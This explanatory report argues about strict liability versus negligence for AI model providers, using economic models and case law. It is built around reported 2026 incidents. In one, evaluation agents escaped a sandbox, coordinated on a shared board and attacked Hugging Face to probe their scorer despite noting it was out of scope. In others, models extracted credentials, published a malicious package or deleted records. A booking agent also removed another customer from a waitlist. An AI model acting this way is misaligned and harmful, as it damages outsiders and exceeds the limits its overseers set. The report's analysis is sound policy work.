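# Strict liability for AI model providers as a deterrent to illegal hacking by AI systems

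## AI systems that broke into computers, and the basic kinds of liability

Strict liability for AI model providers is a proposed legal rule under which the company behind an AI model would pay for the damage whenever the model broke into someone else's computers, no matter how careful the company had been. Supporters hope this would push companies to take better precautions. The idea gained urgency between July and September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. A core dispute, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, is whether a company should pay for all the harm its AI causes or only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable precautions.

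In this report, a model provider is a company that trains a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and offers it to others or runs it itself. A deployer is a business that builds a provider's model into its own product or service. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. An intrusion is access to a computer, account or website without the permission of whoever controls it, even if nobody intended it, as was the case in most of the 2026 incidents.

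### Intrusions during the providers' own tests

Providers decide which safeguards a model needs before release partly by measuring how well it can hack. The usual test is a "capture the flag" task, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Providers switch off the filters that block hacking in their released products so that the measurement is accurate. Safety then depends heavily on how well the test environment is isolated from other systems.

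The largest known failure of those walls happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told its models to hack but had not told them to break into another company.

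METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. It found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. Some wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment but carried on. The attack did not raise their scores. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) revealed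 that OpenAI's version ran no such check.

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest account of the harm. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, obtained working credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in an update to its first public statement that the agents also used four accounts on four other companies' services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The company still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and work out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The visible losses were mostly staff time, specialists' fees and confidentiality.

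OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to search the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three intrusions among about 141,000 test runs. Anthropic added a fourth on September 9. In every case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

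The harm varied widely. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data; Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to enter its database. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations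 from the first three incidents, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic changed its mind about what caused the incidents. In July it described them as closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models, because the test setup was wrong and the models believed what they had been told. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in favour of continuing, and had acted recklessly. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's change of view matters for liability because better procedures can fix a bad setup, but a reckless model may do damage even in a setting that its provider prepared well. Anthropic still believes, however, that proper isolation would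 have prevented all four incidents.

Models from Meta and Google also broke into other companies' systems during tests by Irregular, an outside security firm. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing, after which its model exploited a weakness in a third party's service. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three companies in May and reportedly took no information. Irregular had also run the environment in which Anthropic's first three incidents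 occurred. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problems partly to a human oversight in which an invented name in one exercise matched a real web domain, a mistake that affected several of its customers. A single contractor's error can thus lead to intrusions by models from competing providers.

All of these incidents belong to the testing case, in which a provider's model enters an outsider's system during the provider's own tests. This is the simplest of four situations that any liability rule has to handle, because the provider trained the model, chose the task and removed the safeguards, and no customer was involved. At most, the provider can blame a contractor.

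One incident is a borderline case because the provider supplied the model but another organisation ran the test. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, and that the model was again running without its cyber safeguards.

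### Intrusions by models in other people's hands

In the customer-task case, a customer gives an agent an ordinary, lawful job, and the agent breaks into a system to complete it. The best-known example is small and only partly verified. An Australian man, whom the press calls Andrew, asked his AI assistant to book his gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reported that the agent found a way round the booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent removed another customer from the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third, and it could not undo the change when he told it to.

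The story rests largely on Andrew's own account, and many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, nevertheless took the press report seriously enough to issue a public notice. The notice treated the episode as an agent achieving a goal by means the user had not approved.

The damage was small, but the case has several possible defendants. Andrew set the goal. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate websites, email and calendars. The model was reportedly Anthropic's Claude, though OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, pointed out that nobody had specified which version, and said that the latest models from the leading companies usually refuse such behaviour. The company that made the booking software had reportedly built no check to stop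 one customer from cancelling another's booking. Anthropic has argued that the faults it found in its testing incidents are unlikely to appear in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and the normal safeguards are running. Andrew's account, if accurate, is minor evidence against that claim.

In the misuse case, a person deliberately uses a provider's hosted model to hack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that used Claude for espionage. The company detected it in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Smith (2025) reported Anthropic's claim to have thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further malicious operations, from hacking to fraud, that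 the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Misuse is harder to blame on the provider, because a criminal chose to do the harm. But the attacker's commands pass through the provider's computers, where the provider can look for signs of an attack and close the account. That ability is the main reason to make the provider pay. Another reason is that a victim may have little hope of collecting damages from the attacker if it is a foreign intelligence service.

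Providers lose this point of control with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run on their own machines. The provider cannot watch what the model does there, withdraw it, or stop a user from removing its safeguards. None of the intrusions described above has turned out to involve an open-weight model. But when Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, it did not know whether the agents ran on a hosted model or an open-weight one, and this remained unclear for several days. OpenAI expects that models outside its control, including open ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of its own agents. A business may also build a customer's agent on an open model in a rented data centre, so the open-weight case can overlap with both misuse and customer tasks.

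*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, similarly divides intrusions into those that a user orders, those that follow from broad or vague instructions, and those that neither the developer nor the operator anticipated. These categories are based on what people intended, which matters greatly in criminal law. For a rule meant to change providers' behaviour, it matters at least as much who was running the model and who could have stopped it.

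### The kinds of liability

Under negligence, people must pay for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper who mops the floor without putting out a warning sign must pay a customer who slips, but probably would not have to if he had put out the sign and dried the floor promptly. Porcaro (2026) notes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that most injury claims in the United States are based on negligence.

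Some of the 2026 victims might well win on this ground. Anthropic itself wrote that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI has a stronger defence, since its agents got out through a then-unknown flaw in another company's software. But one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and a court would want to know why the tests continued.

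Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm you cause, even if you weren't careless. American courts apply it to activities that remain very risky even when done carefully, which they call "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous". Porcaro's example is blasting with dynamite. Tunnels and mines need it, but debris sometimes lands where nobody expected, and the blasting company pays for the damage however many precautions it took. The injured neighbour must still prove that the blast caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If strict liability applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's defence would be irrelevant.

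Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries that defective products cause. If a new kettle has a faulty switch and scalds its owner, the owner has to show that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not who at the factory made the mistake. The rule is only partly strict, because when the complaint is about the whole design rather than one bad kettle, courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to a negligence test. A model that breaks into computers would usually raise this design question, since every copy of it is the same.

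Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that somebody else committed. If a restaurant's delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while taking a meal to a customer, the restaurant pays, even if it chose and trained the driver well. An AI agent is like the driver in that it works on somebody's behalf and chooses its own methods. But an agent is not a person who can commit a legal wrong, and it is often unclear who its "employer" would be. In the gym case, it could just as easily be Andrew as Anthropic.

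### What would make strict liability workable

Strict liability can work as a deterrent only if four practical conditions hold, and a rule that seems fair in principle can fail any of them.

For strict liability to deter a provider, victims' claims must reach it. A victim has to notice the intrusion, find out whose model was behind it and bring a case that does not stall over the conduct of a contractor, deployer or user. The record so far is poor. Hugging Face detected its intruder but could not identify it until OpenAI came forward, and the two companies that Anthropic reached did not know they had grounds for a claim.

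Damages must roughly match the harm a model causes, because much smaller damages would give providers too little reason to take care, and much larger ones would lead them to hold back useful products. The harm from the 2026 incidents would be hard to measure. The known losses are exposed data, deleted records, days of repair work and one stranger's lost place in a queue. Much of this is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property, and courts are often reluctant to award damages for it.

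The provider must respond with better precautions rather than evasion. Precautions include stronger isolation, closer monitoring and more cautious models. A provider could evade liability by moving risky tests into a separate company with few assets, or by looking less hard for intrusions. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to review its own records, and it published them before any victim had complained. A company that had to pay for every intrusion it uncovered would have a reason not to review its records.

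Finally, the useful activity lost to strict liability must be worth giving up. Some of it clearly would be, such as hacking tests run with an open internet connection. But hacking tests also show providers which safeguards a model needs, and the skills that let a model break into a system also help the people who defend it. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion, it first tried to analyse the intruder's commands with hosted models from commercial providers, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. The company finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. If strict liability led providers to tighten those filters further, companies in Hugging Face's position would find it harder to investigate attacks.

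## How strict liability is meant to change what a provider does

The case for strict liability as a deterrent rests on an economic model of accidents. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) asked how self-interested people and companies would behave under each rule if they could choose both how carefully to do something (the care level) and how much of it to do (the activity level). For a model provider, care includes isolating its tests and watching the logs, while activity includes how many agents it runs and whether it lets them onto the open internet.

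Shavell judged the rules by the benefits people get from their activities, minus accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. By this measure the best number of intrusions is above zero, because at some point preventing another one costs more than the damage it would do. To keep the comparison simple, Shavell assumed that lawsuits cost nothing and that nobody minds bearing risk. The result also depends on victims noticing the harm and defendants being able to pay for it, and both conditions may fail in AI intrusions.

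### Why both rules can produce the right care

Suppose a provider spends x on precautions. The probability of an intrusion is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an intrusion causes a loss of L. The expected harm is p(x)L, and the total cost to society is x + p(x)L. The right level of care, x₀, minimizes this total. At x₀, the last dollar spent on precautions prevents one dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the provider pays for both the precautions and the harm, so its expected cost is x + p(x)L, the same as society's. It minimizes that cost by choosing x₀. The court has to establish only that the provider's model caused the harm and how large the loss was.

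Under negligence, the court sets a standard of care and the provider pays damages only if it falls short. If the standard is x₀, a provider that meets it spends x₀ and owes nothing more. A provider that spends less pays x + p(x)L, which is at least x₀ + p(x₀)L and therefore more than x₀. Spending more than x₀ gains it nothing, so the provider chooses x₀ here too. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, credits the economist J.P. Brown with first proving this in 1973.

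In a hypothetical example, a provider's agents do jobs on the open internet that bring in $1.5 million a year before any spending on safety. Without a safeguard, they cause 10 intrusions a year, which cost the victims $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. A safeguard costing $1 million would cut intrusions to 4 and the harm to $0.8 million. It is worth buying because the $1.2 million in harm it would prevent is more than it costs.

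The provider buys the safeguard under either rule, because it costs $1 million and prevents $1.2 million of harm. Under strict liability, it lowers the provider's combined bill for precautions and damages from $2 million to $1.8 million. Under negligence, a court would consider it careless to leave out a safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs, so the provider would pay either $2 million in damages or $1 million for the safeguard.

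### Why only strict liability covers the harm that remains

Once the provider has bought the safeguard, its agents earn $0.5 million a year but still cause four intrusions, which cost other people $0.8 million. Under negligence, the provider owes those people nothing because it has taken reasonable care, so it keeps the agents running. Under strict liability, it would owe them $0.8 million and lose $0.3 million a year, so it takes the agents off the open internet.

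| Provider's choice (hypothetical) | Provider's yearly result under negligence | Provider's yearly result under strict liability | Combined result for provider and victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agents without the safeguard | −$0.5m | −$0.5m | −$0.5m |
| Run the agents with the safeguard | +$0.5m | −$0.3m | −$0.3m |
| Keep the agents off the open internet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under strict liability, the provider's results match the combined results in every row. Under negligence, the two differ only when the provider has taken reasonable care, but that difference is enough to change its decision. The comparison assumes that the provider's income reflects all the good its agents do. If the agents also benefit people who pay nothing, taking them offline might be a mistake.

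The same reasoning applies to how many runs a provider carries out. Let z be the number of runs and b(z) the benefit from them, and let x and p(x) now be the cost of care and the chance of an intrusion for each run. Society does best if the provider adds runs until the benefit of one more falls to x₀ + p(x₀)L, which is where a strictly liable provider stops. A provider liable only for negligence continues until that benefit falls to x₀, because it does not pay for the remaining expected harm, p(x₀)L.

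Strict liability therefore works like a charge on each run. If the provider in the example made 100,000 runs a year, the remaining $0.8 million of harm would come to $8 a run, and the provider would drop only the runs worth less than that after their other costs. At the hypothetical $200,000 each, the three intrusions in Anthropic's roughly 141,000 test runs would have meant a charge of about $4 a run. Few providers would give up a useful hacking test to save $4, but the $600,000 total would be a good reason to check that the tests were properly isolated, so strict liability would affect testing mainly through care. It would reduce the number of tests more if the true losses were larger or if many intrusions had gone unnoticed.

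The activity level matters more when more harm remains after reasonable care. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) accepts that the activity-level problem is insignificant where due care would prevent most of the harm. That may be true of hacking tests, since Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its intrusions. It is less likely to be true of agents that work for customers, because they need access to outside systems for tasks such as booking a gym class.

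For agents that a provider sells, strict liability reduces use by raising prices. Shavell illustrated this with taxis in a 1980 article. If taxi drivers are liable only for negligence, careful drivers pay nothing for the pedestrians they still hit, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. If drivers are strictly liable, fares rise by the expected cost of those accidents and some passengers decide the ride isn't worth it. Similarly, a strictly liable provider would charge more for an agent likely to break into computer systems, and customers would stop using it for trivial jobs.

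The victims of an intrusion can't produce this effect themselves, because they are not the provider's customers. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Gabriel Weil, a law professor who advocates strict liability for AI, argues that users harmed by an AI system can switch to a competitor, but outsiders have no such leverage. He concludes that providers will spend too little on protecting outsiders unless the law intervenes.

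### Precautions that courts cannot see

The proof that negligence leads to the right care assumes that courts know what the right care is and can tell whether the provider took it. Shavell argues in his 2018 article that courts get this wrong in practice. They may misjudge what a precaution costs, how much it helps, or how careful the defendant was. Some precautions never come up in court at all. A construction company might know that its old crane ought to be replaced, but also know that an injured person would struggle to prove it. The company can keep the crane under negligence, whereas strict liability makes it weigh the price of a new one against the accidents the old one will cause.

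Under a negligence rule, courts would struggle to judge many of an AI provider's decisions. A court can find out whether a test environment had a working internet connection, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether engineers should have rewarded caution more heavily during training, read more of the agents' reasoning, or delayed a release by a month to study a strange result. Shavell adds in his 2008 article that negligence is poor at encouraging research and development, because courts can't easily say how much research a careful company would have done.

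Research can change the result of the worked example. Suppose spending another $0.1 million on research into a more cautious model would cut the remaining four intrusions to one, but no court would fault the provider for not doing so. Under negligence, the provider gains nothing from the research, so it skips it and keeps its $0.5 million profit, and the four intrusions continue. Under strict liability, the research saves the provider $0.6 million in damages. After paying for the safeguard, the research and the damages from the one remaining intrusion, it still earns $0.2 million. The agents stay online and do much less damage. This is a better argument for strict liability than the version in which the provider stops running them, though it depends on such research being possible at that price.

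Negligence can lead a provider to take more care than is worthwhile if it isn't sure where a court would set the standard, because falling just short makes it liable for the whole loss. Courts could also deliberately require extra care. Shavell showed in 1980 that when a court can't control the activity level, the best standard is usually somewhat higher than x₀, partly because stricter requirements make the activity less attractive. In the example, requiring another $0.6 million of precautions would turn the provider's $0.5 million profit into a $0.1 million loss. But the court tends to lack the information it would need to choose that figure sensibly.

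Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide whether the provider took reasonable care. That makes each claim simpler, but more victims would have a claim, so the system isn't necessarily cheaper to run. Shavell considers it unclear which effect is larger. He also cites estimates that lawyers, litigants' time and other costs of the liability system as a whole come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. For small intrusions, these costs could easily exceed the value of the deterrence.

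### What happens to the victims' own precautions

Potential victims can also prevent accidents, and negligence gives them more reason to do so than strict liability does. Under negligence, victims bear their own losses when the injurer was careful, whereas under strict liability the injurer always pays. The usual remedy is to reduce or refuse compensation to careless victims, but courts can't see all of a victim's precautions either. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm alone can give both sides the right incentives about how much of an activity to engage in, because each side would have to bear the full loss. Negligence combined with a tax on the risky activity could provide both incentives.

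Shavell still thinks that strict liability is usually the better choice. Injurers tend to have more precautions available than victims do, and more complicated ones, so courts miss more of them. Victims such as pedestrians also already have a strong reason to avoid being hurt, even if someone else would pay their medical bills. But he concedes that this second reason doesn't apply when only property is at risk.

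That concession matters for AI intrusions because their victims have mostly lost data, confidentiality and staff time. Victims' precautions can also be complicated, such as installing security updates promptly, limiting what each set of credentials gives access to and watching for unusual activity. The general presumption in favour of strict liability is therefore weaker for hacking than for blasting.

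Strict liability for providers should do little to make potential victims careless about security, as long as ordinary hackers remain a serious threat. Companies already have to defend themselves against human criminals who will never compensate them, so leaving a database open because an AI provider might someday pay for the damage would be a foolish risk.

### Weil's argument about failures with no known precaution

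So far the problem with negligence has been that courts may overlook a precaution. Weil argues that for some AI failures there is no precaution to overlook. He develops the case in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review, and in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript of July 2026, as well as in shorter essays. The argument has five steps:

1. Negligence cases are about particular precautions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a smaller car would have been good enough.
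2. Courts will treat AI companies in the same way. They will ask whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a system when nobody fully understands how to control it.
3. Some harmful behaviour has no known precaution. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Weil as attributing such failures to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent".
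4. Victims of these failures can't identify anything that the company should have done differently, so they lose.
5. The company could still have avoided the harm by waiting, or by not running the system. Strict liability gives it a financial reason to consider doing so.

Weil's 2025 essay gives an example close to the customer-task case. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The user has not been careless. To win against the provider, the victims would have to prove that a specific precaution would have prevented the theft, and there may not have been one.

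*Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's essay for the magazine Noema, uses the same reasoning to argue that if a model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack and the best available safeguards aren't good enough, the responsible choice may be to hold the model back until they improve. Weil thinks the company should make this decision, because it knows more than any regulator about what its model can do. He doesn't expect strict liability to slow progress much. It would start to hold companies back only when the damages they expected to pay came close to the benefits of their product, and he thinks they should hesitate then. The worked example, with $0.8 million of harm and $0.5 million of profit, is such a case.

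If no precaution is available, strict liability can't improve care in the short run. It can only reduce the activity or encourage research into new precautions. Weil admits that the incentive for research would be incomplete, because safety research is a public good and a company that pays for a discovery captures little of its value. He expects most developers to invest too little in it even if they have to pay for all the harm they cause. Strict liability could therefore lead a provider to delay the activity but still do too little of the research that would make the delay unnecessary.

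### Whether running the model can itself be careless

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an earlier summary of Weil's research, said that other legal scholars disputed his account of existing law only "on the margin". But Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School disputes a central part of that account. He agrees that the real mistake may be releasing a model with unpredictable behaviour, but he denies that negligence law has to ignore that mistake.

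Ramakrishnan first argues that a court need not treat the decision to release a model as a question of activity, meaning whether the company released too much. The court could equally say that the company was careless in how it developed and released models, a description Ramakrishnan finds more natural.

Ramakrishnan also argues that courts can find it negligent to engage in an activity at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, Lord Reid, one of the judges, wrote that if people couldn't play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Ramakrishnan thinks judges don't ask whether a driver's trip was worthwhile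 because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but it hasn't accepted the risk of releasing an AI system whose dangerous behaviour nobody can predict.

Juries might be even less sympathetic to the company. Under California's standard jury instructions, people are negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation. The instructions don't distinguish between how carefully someone does something and whether they should do it at all. If a company told a jury that it had released a model whose behaviour it had no way to prevent, it might risk punitive damages, which are meant to punish especially bad conduct. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company instead answered that it had tested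 the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps.

Ramakrishnan shows that Weil's claim is too strong, because negligence law can cover the decision to run a dangerous model. Hugging Face, for example, could argue that a careful company would have paused its tests after the warning in late May. It wouldn't have to name the technical fix that OpenAI missed. As providers disclose more incidents, it becomes harder for any of them to argue that nobody could have expected another.

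Courts can reach this decision, but providers may not expect them to. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US law, describes negligence claims against a defendant's entire activity as uncommon. Shavell suggests that such claims are uncommon because courts lack the information to judge how much of an activity is desirable. Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly decide whether a product is too dangerous to sell, which is also a complicated question.

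The drug case is a limited precedent, however, because it concerned a product that nobody should use. A general-purpose model has millions of legitimate uses, so a court would find it hard to conclude that the provider should never have released it. Many of a provider's decisions are also matters of degree, such as how many agents to run, which customers may use them and which websites they may visit. A jury might well condemn a company for ignoring a clear warning, but it is much less likely to decide that 60,000 runs were reasonable and 100,000 were too many.

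AI companies have not argued in the early lawsuits that nobody could have prevented the harm, but this is limited evidence of how they would defend a hacking case. Most of those lawsuits involve chatbots that allegedly encouraged their own users to harm themselves, and the companies had obvious precautions to point to, such as monitoring for signs of distress. A provider whose agent invented a new way to break into a stranger's computer might argue that nobody could have prevented it.

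In the worked example, the provider earns $0.5 million and causes $0.8 million of harm after buying the safeguard. If the chance that courts would hold it liable merely for running the agents is q, its expected damages are q × $0.8 million. These exceed its profit, giving it a reason to stop running the agents, only if q is greater than 62.5%. If the provider thinks that victims would win half of their cases, it expects to pay $0.4 million and keeps running them. Under strict liability, it knows that it would be liable, although it might still hope that some victims never identify it.

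The dispute is therefore mostly about how often negligence liability would work. It should work reasonably well against a provider that ignored a warning or released a model it knew to be dangerous. But it is unlikely to make a careful provider run fewer agents when the harm they still cause despite that care exceeds their value. Strict liability has a real advantage in that case.

Ramakrishnan has other reasons for preferring negligence, including how it treats benefits to outsiders and companies that could not afford to pay for a catastrophe. He and Weil also disagree about how much to expect from lawsuits of any kind. In a 2024 article with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, Ramakrishnan described lawsuits as mainly a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly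 with the central problem.

### How much evidence there is for the deterrent effect

The theory is better developed than the evidence that strict liability reduces accidents. Shavell's 2008 article leaves the empirical research to a survey by Daniel Kessler and Daniel Rubinfeld. His 2018 article recommends strict liability for a wide range of dangerous activities, such as hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas, but he relies on what he calls "empirical intuitions" to judge whether the rule reduces risk better than negligence. The intuitions are sensible, but they don't show how many accidents a change of rule would prevent. Without such a figure, nobody can say whether strict liability would stop most AI intrusions or only a few.

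Some of the existing evidence is about how lawsuits deter companies, and it complicates the case for strict liability. Ramakrishnan cites a book by the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, which reports that several empirical studies found companies are deterred more by the damage a lawsuit does to their reputation than by the money they might lose. Research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds on the car industry found that private lawyers investigating accidents had helped bring about recalls.

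Shavell's model leaves out reputation. It counts damages as the only punishment, so a rule under which the company pays more often must deter more. If bad publicity matters more to the company than damages, a negligence rule could deter more. To prove negligence, a victim has to find out what the company knew, which warnings it ignored and which precautions it rejected, and the public may then learn about them too. A strictly liable company could pay for the harm without any of this coming out. A provider that depends on the trust of businesses and governments might fear a court's finding that it had been reckless more than it fears paying a few hundred thousand dollars.

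This argument favours negligence only if victims sue and their cases go far enough to reveal something. It may also matter less for AI than for cars, because the providers themselves published much of the embarrassing detail about the 2026 intrusions. Ramakrishnan thinks the argument has merit, but not enough to justify denying victims an easier way to prove their case when a model has obviously malfunctioned. He expects many victims to look for evidence of wrongdoing anyway, because it can increase their damages.

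Even good evidence from other industries would apply only partly to AI. The leading providers are large companies with lawyers and financial planners, so they should respond to expected costs at least as rationally as the drivers and hunters in Shavell's examples. But the victim of an AI intrusion may not notice it, whereas someone hit by a falling crane knows that an accident has happened and can usually find out whose crane it was. If a provider expects to hear about only half of the harm it causes, strict liability gives it only half of the intended incentive. In the worked example, it would then expect to pay $0.4 million for the remaining intrusions instead of $0.8 million, and it would leave its agents online.

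Measuring the effect on AI directly would be difficult too. If one state adopted strict liability, a provider might change its behavior everywhere, because the same models serve customers across the country. Researchers would then have no unaffected group for comparison. After the law changed, reported intrusions could also rise only because victims had a better reason to look for them.

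## Treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

American courts could make AI providers strictly liable without a new statute if they decided that developing or running advanced AI is abnormally dangerous. They have long treated blasting as abnormally dangerous, but they are slow to add new activities to the category. The conditions for inclusion also come from accidents in which something physical escaped, so they are hard to apply to hacking.

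### From a burst reservoir to the modern tests

The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water ran down the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but he had to pay for the damage. In the lower court, Justice Blackburn reasoned that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

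The facts of Rylands v. Fletcher are close to those of some of the 2026 testing incidents, in which a model got out through a gap that a contractor had missed. A provider that blamed its contractor would be in much the same position as Rylands.

American courts developed the rule largely through cases about explosions. In November 1962, contractors digging a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage. The blast wrecked the building, and both its owner and the owner of a car inside sued for damage. Neither tried to prove at trial that the contractors had been careless. Since 1893, New York had required such proof unless the blast threw rocks or other material onto the property. In this case, the shock wave had done the damage. In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), which appears in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, the state's highest court dropped that distinction.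 Anyone who blasts now has to pay for damage to neighbouring property, however the blast causes it, without proof of carelessness.

Courts that impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities accept that those activities may be useful. In *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon Corp.* (1991), a federal court in Virginia quoted an earlier court's statement that the law tolerates such an activity, but the company must "pay its way" by insuring the public against the harm.

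The American Law Institute has defined the category differently in each edition of its Restatement of Torts. The original edition called an activity "ultrahazardous" if it carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate, and if it was not in common usage. As the Oregon Supreme Court noted in *Koos v. Roth*, the place and the social value of the activity didn't matter. The Second Restatement (1977) gave courts six factors to consider:

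1. whether there is a high risk of some harm to people, land or movable property;
2. whether the harm is likely to be great;
3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
4. how common the activity is;
5. whether the activity suits the place where it happens;
6. whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Third Restatement (2010) replaced these six factors with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Many courts still use the six factors, so the same intrusion could have different legal consequences in different states.

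### The proposals to add AI to the list

AI providers say that their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, concludes from these statements that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, which is the usual reason for calling an activity ultrahazardous. Under his proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable, meaning that a victim could collect the full damages from either. Courts would not have to judge how careful the provider had been.

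Weil compares developing frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger. In *‘Strict liability’*, a November 2026 article for The Conversation, Desai also compares it with explosives and argues that strict liability would shift risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes from AI.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applied the six factors to an AI tool that selects patients for extra medical care and that favoured white patients over Black ones. She concluded that using the tool may be abnormally dangerous. Her main argument is that AI is unpredictable. If its makers don't know what a system will do, victims will struggle to prove which harms the makers should have foreseen. For AI, she would drop the factors about common usage and place, and combine strict liability with compulsory insurance like that required of nuclear operators. She would limit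 strict liability to particular uses of AI, and to cases where they injure people or damage land or personal property.

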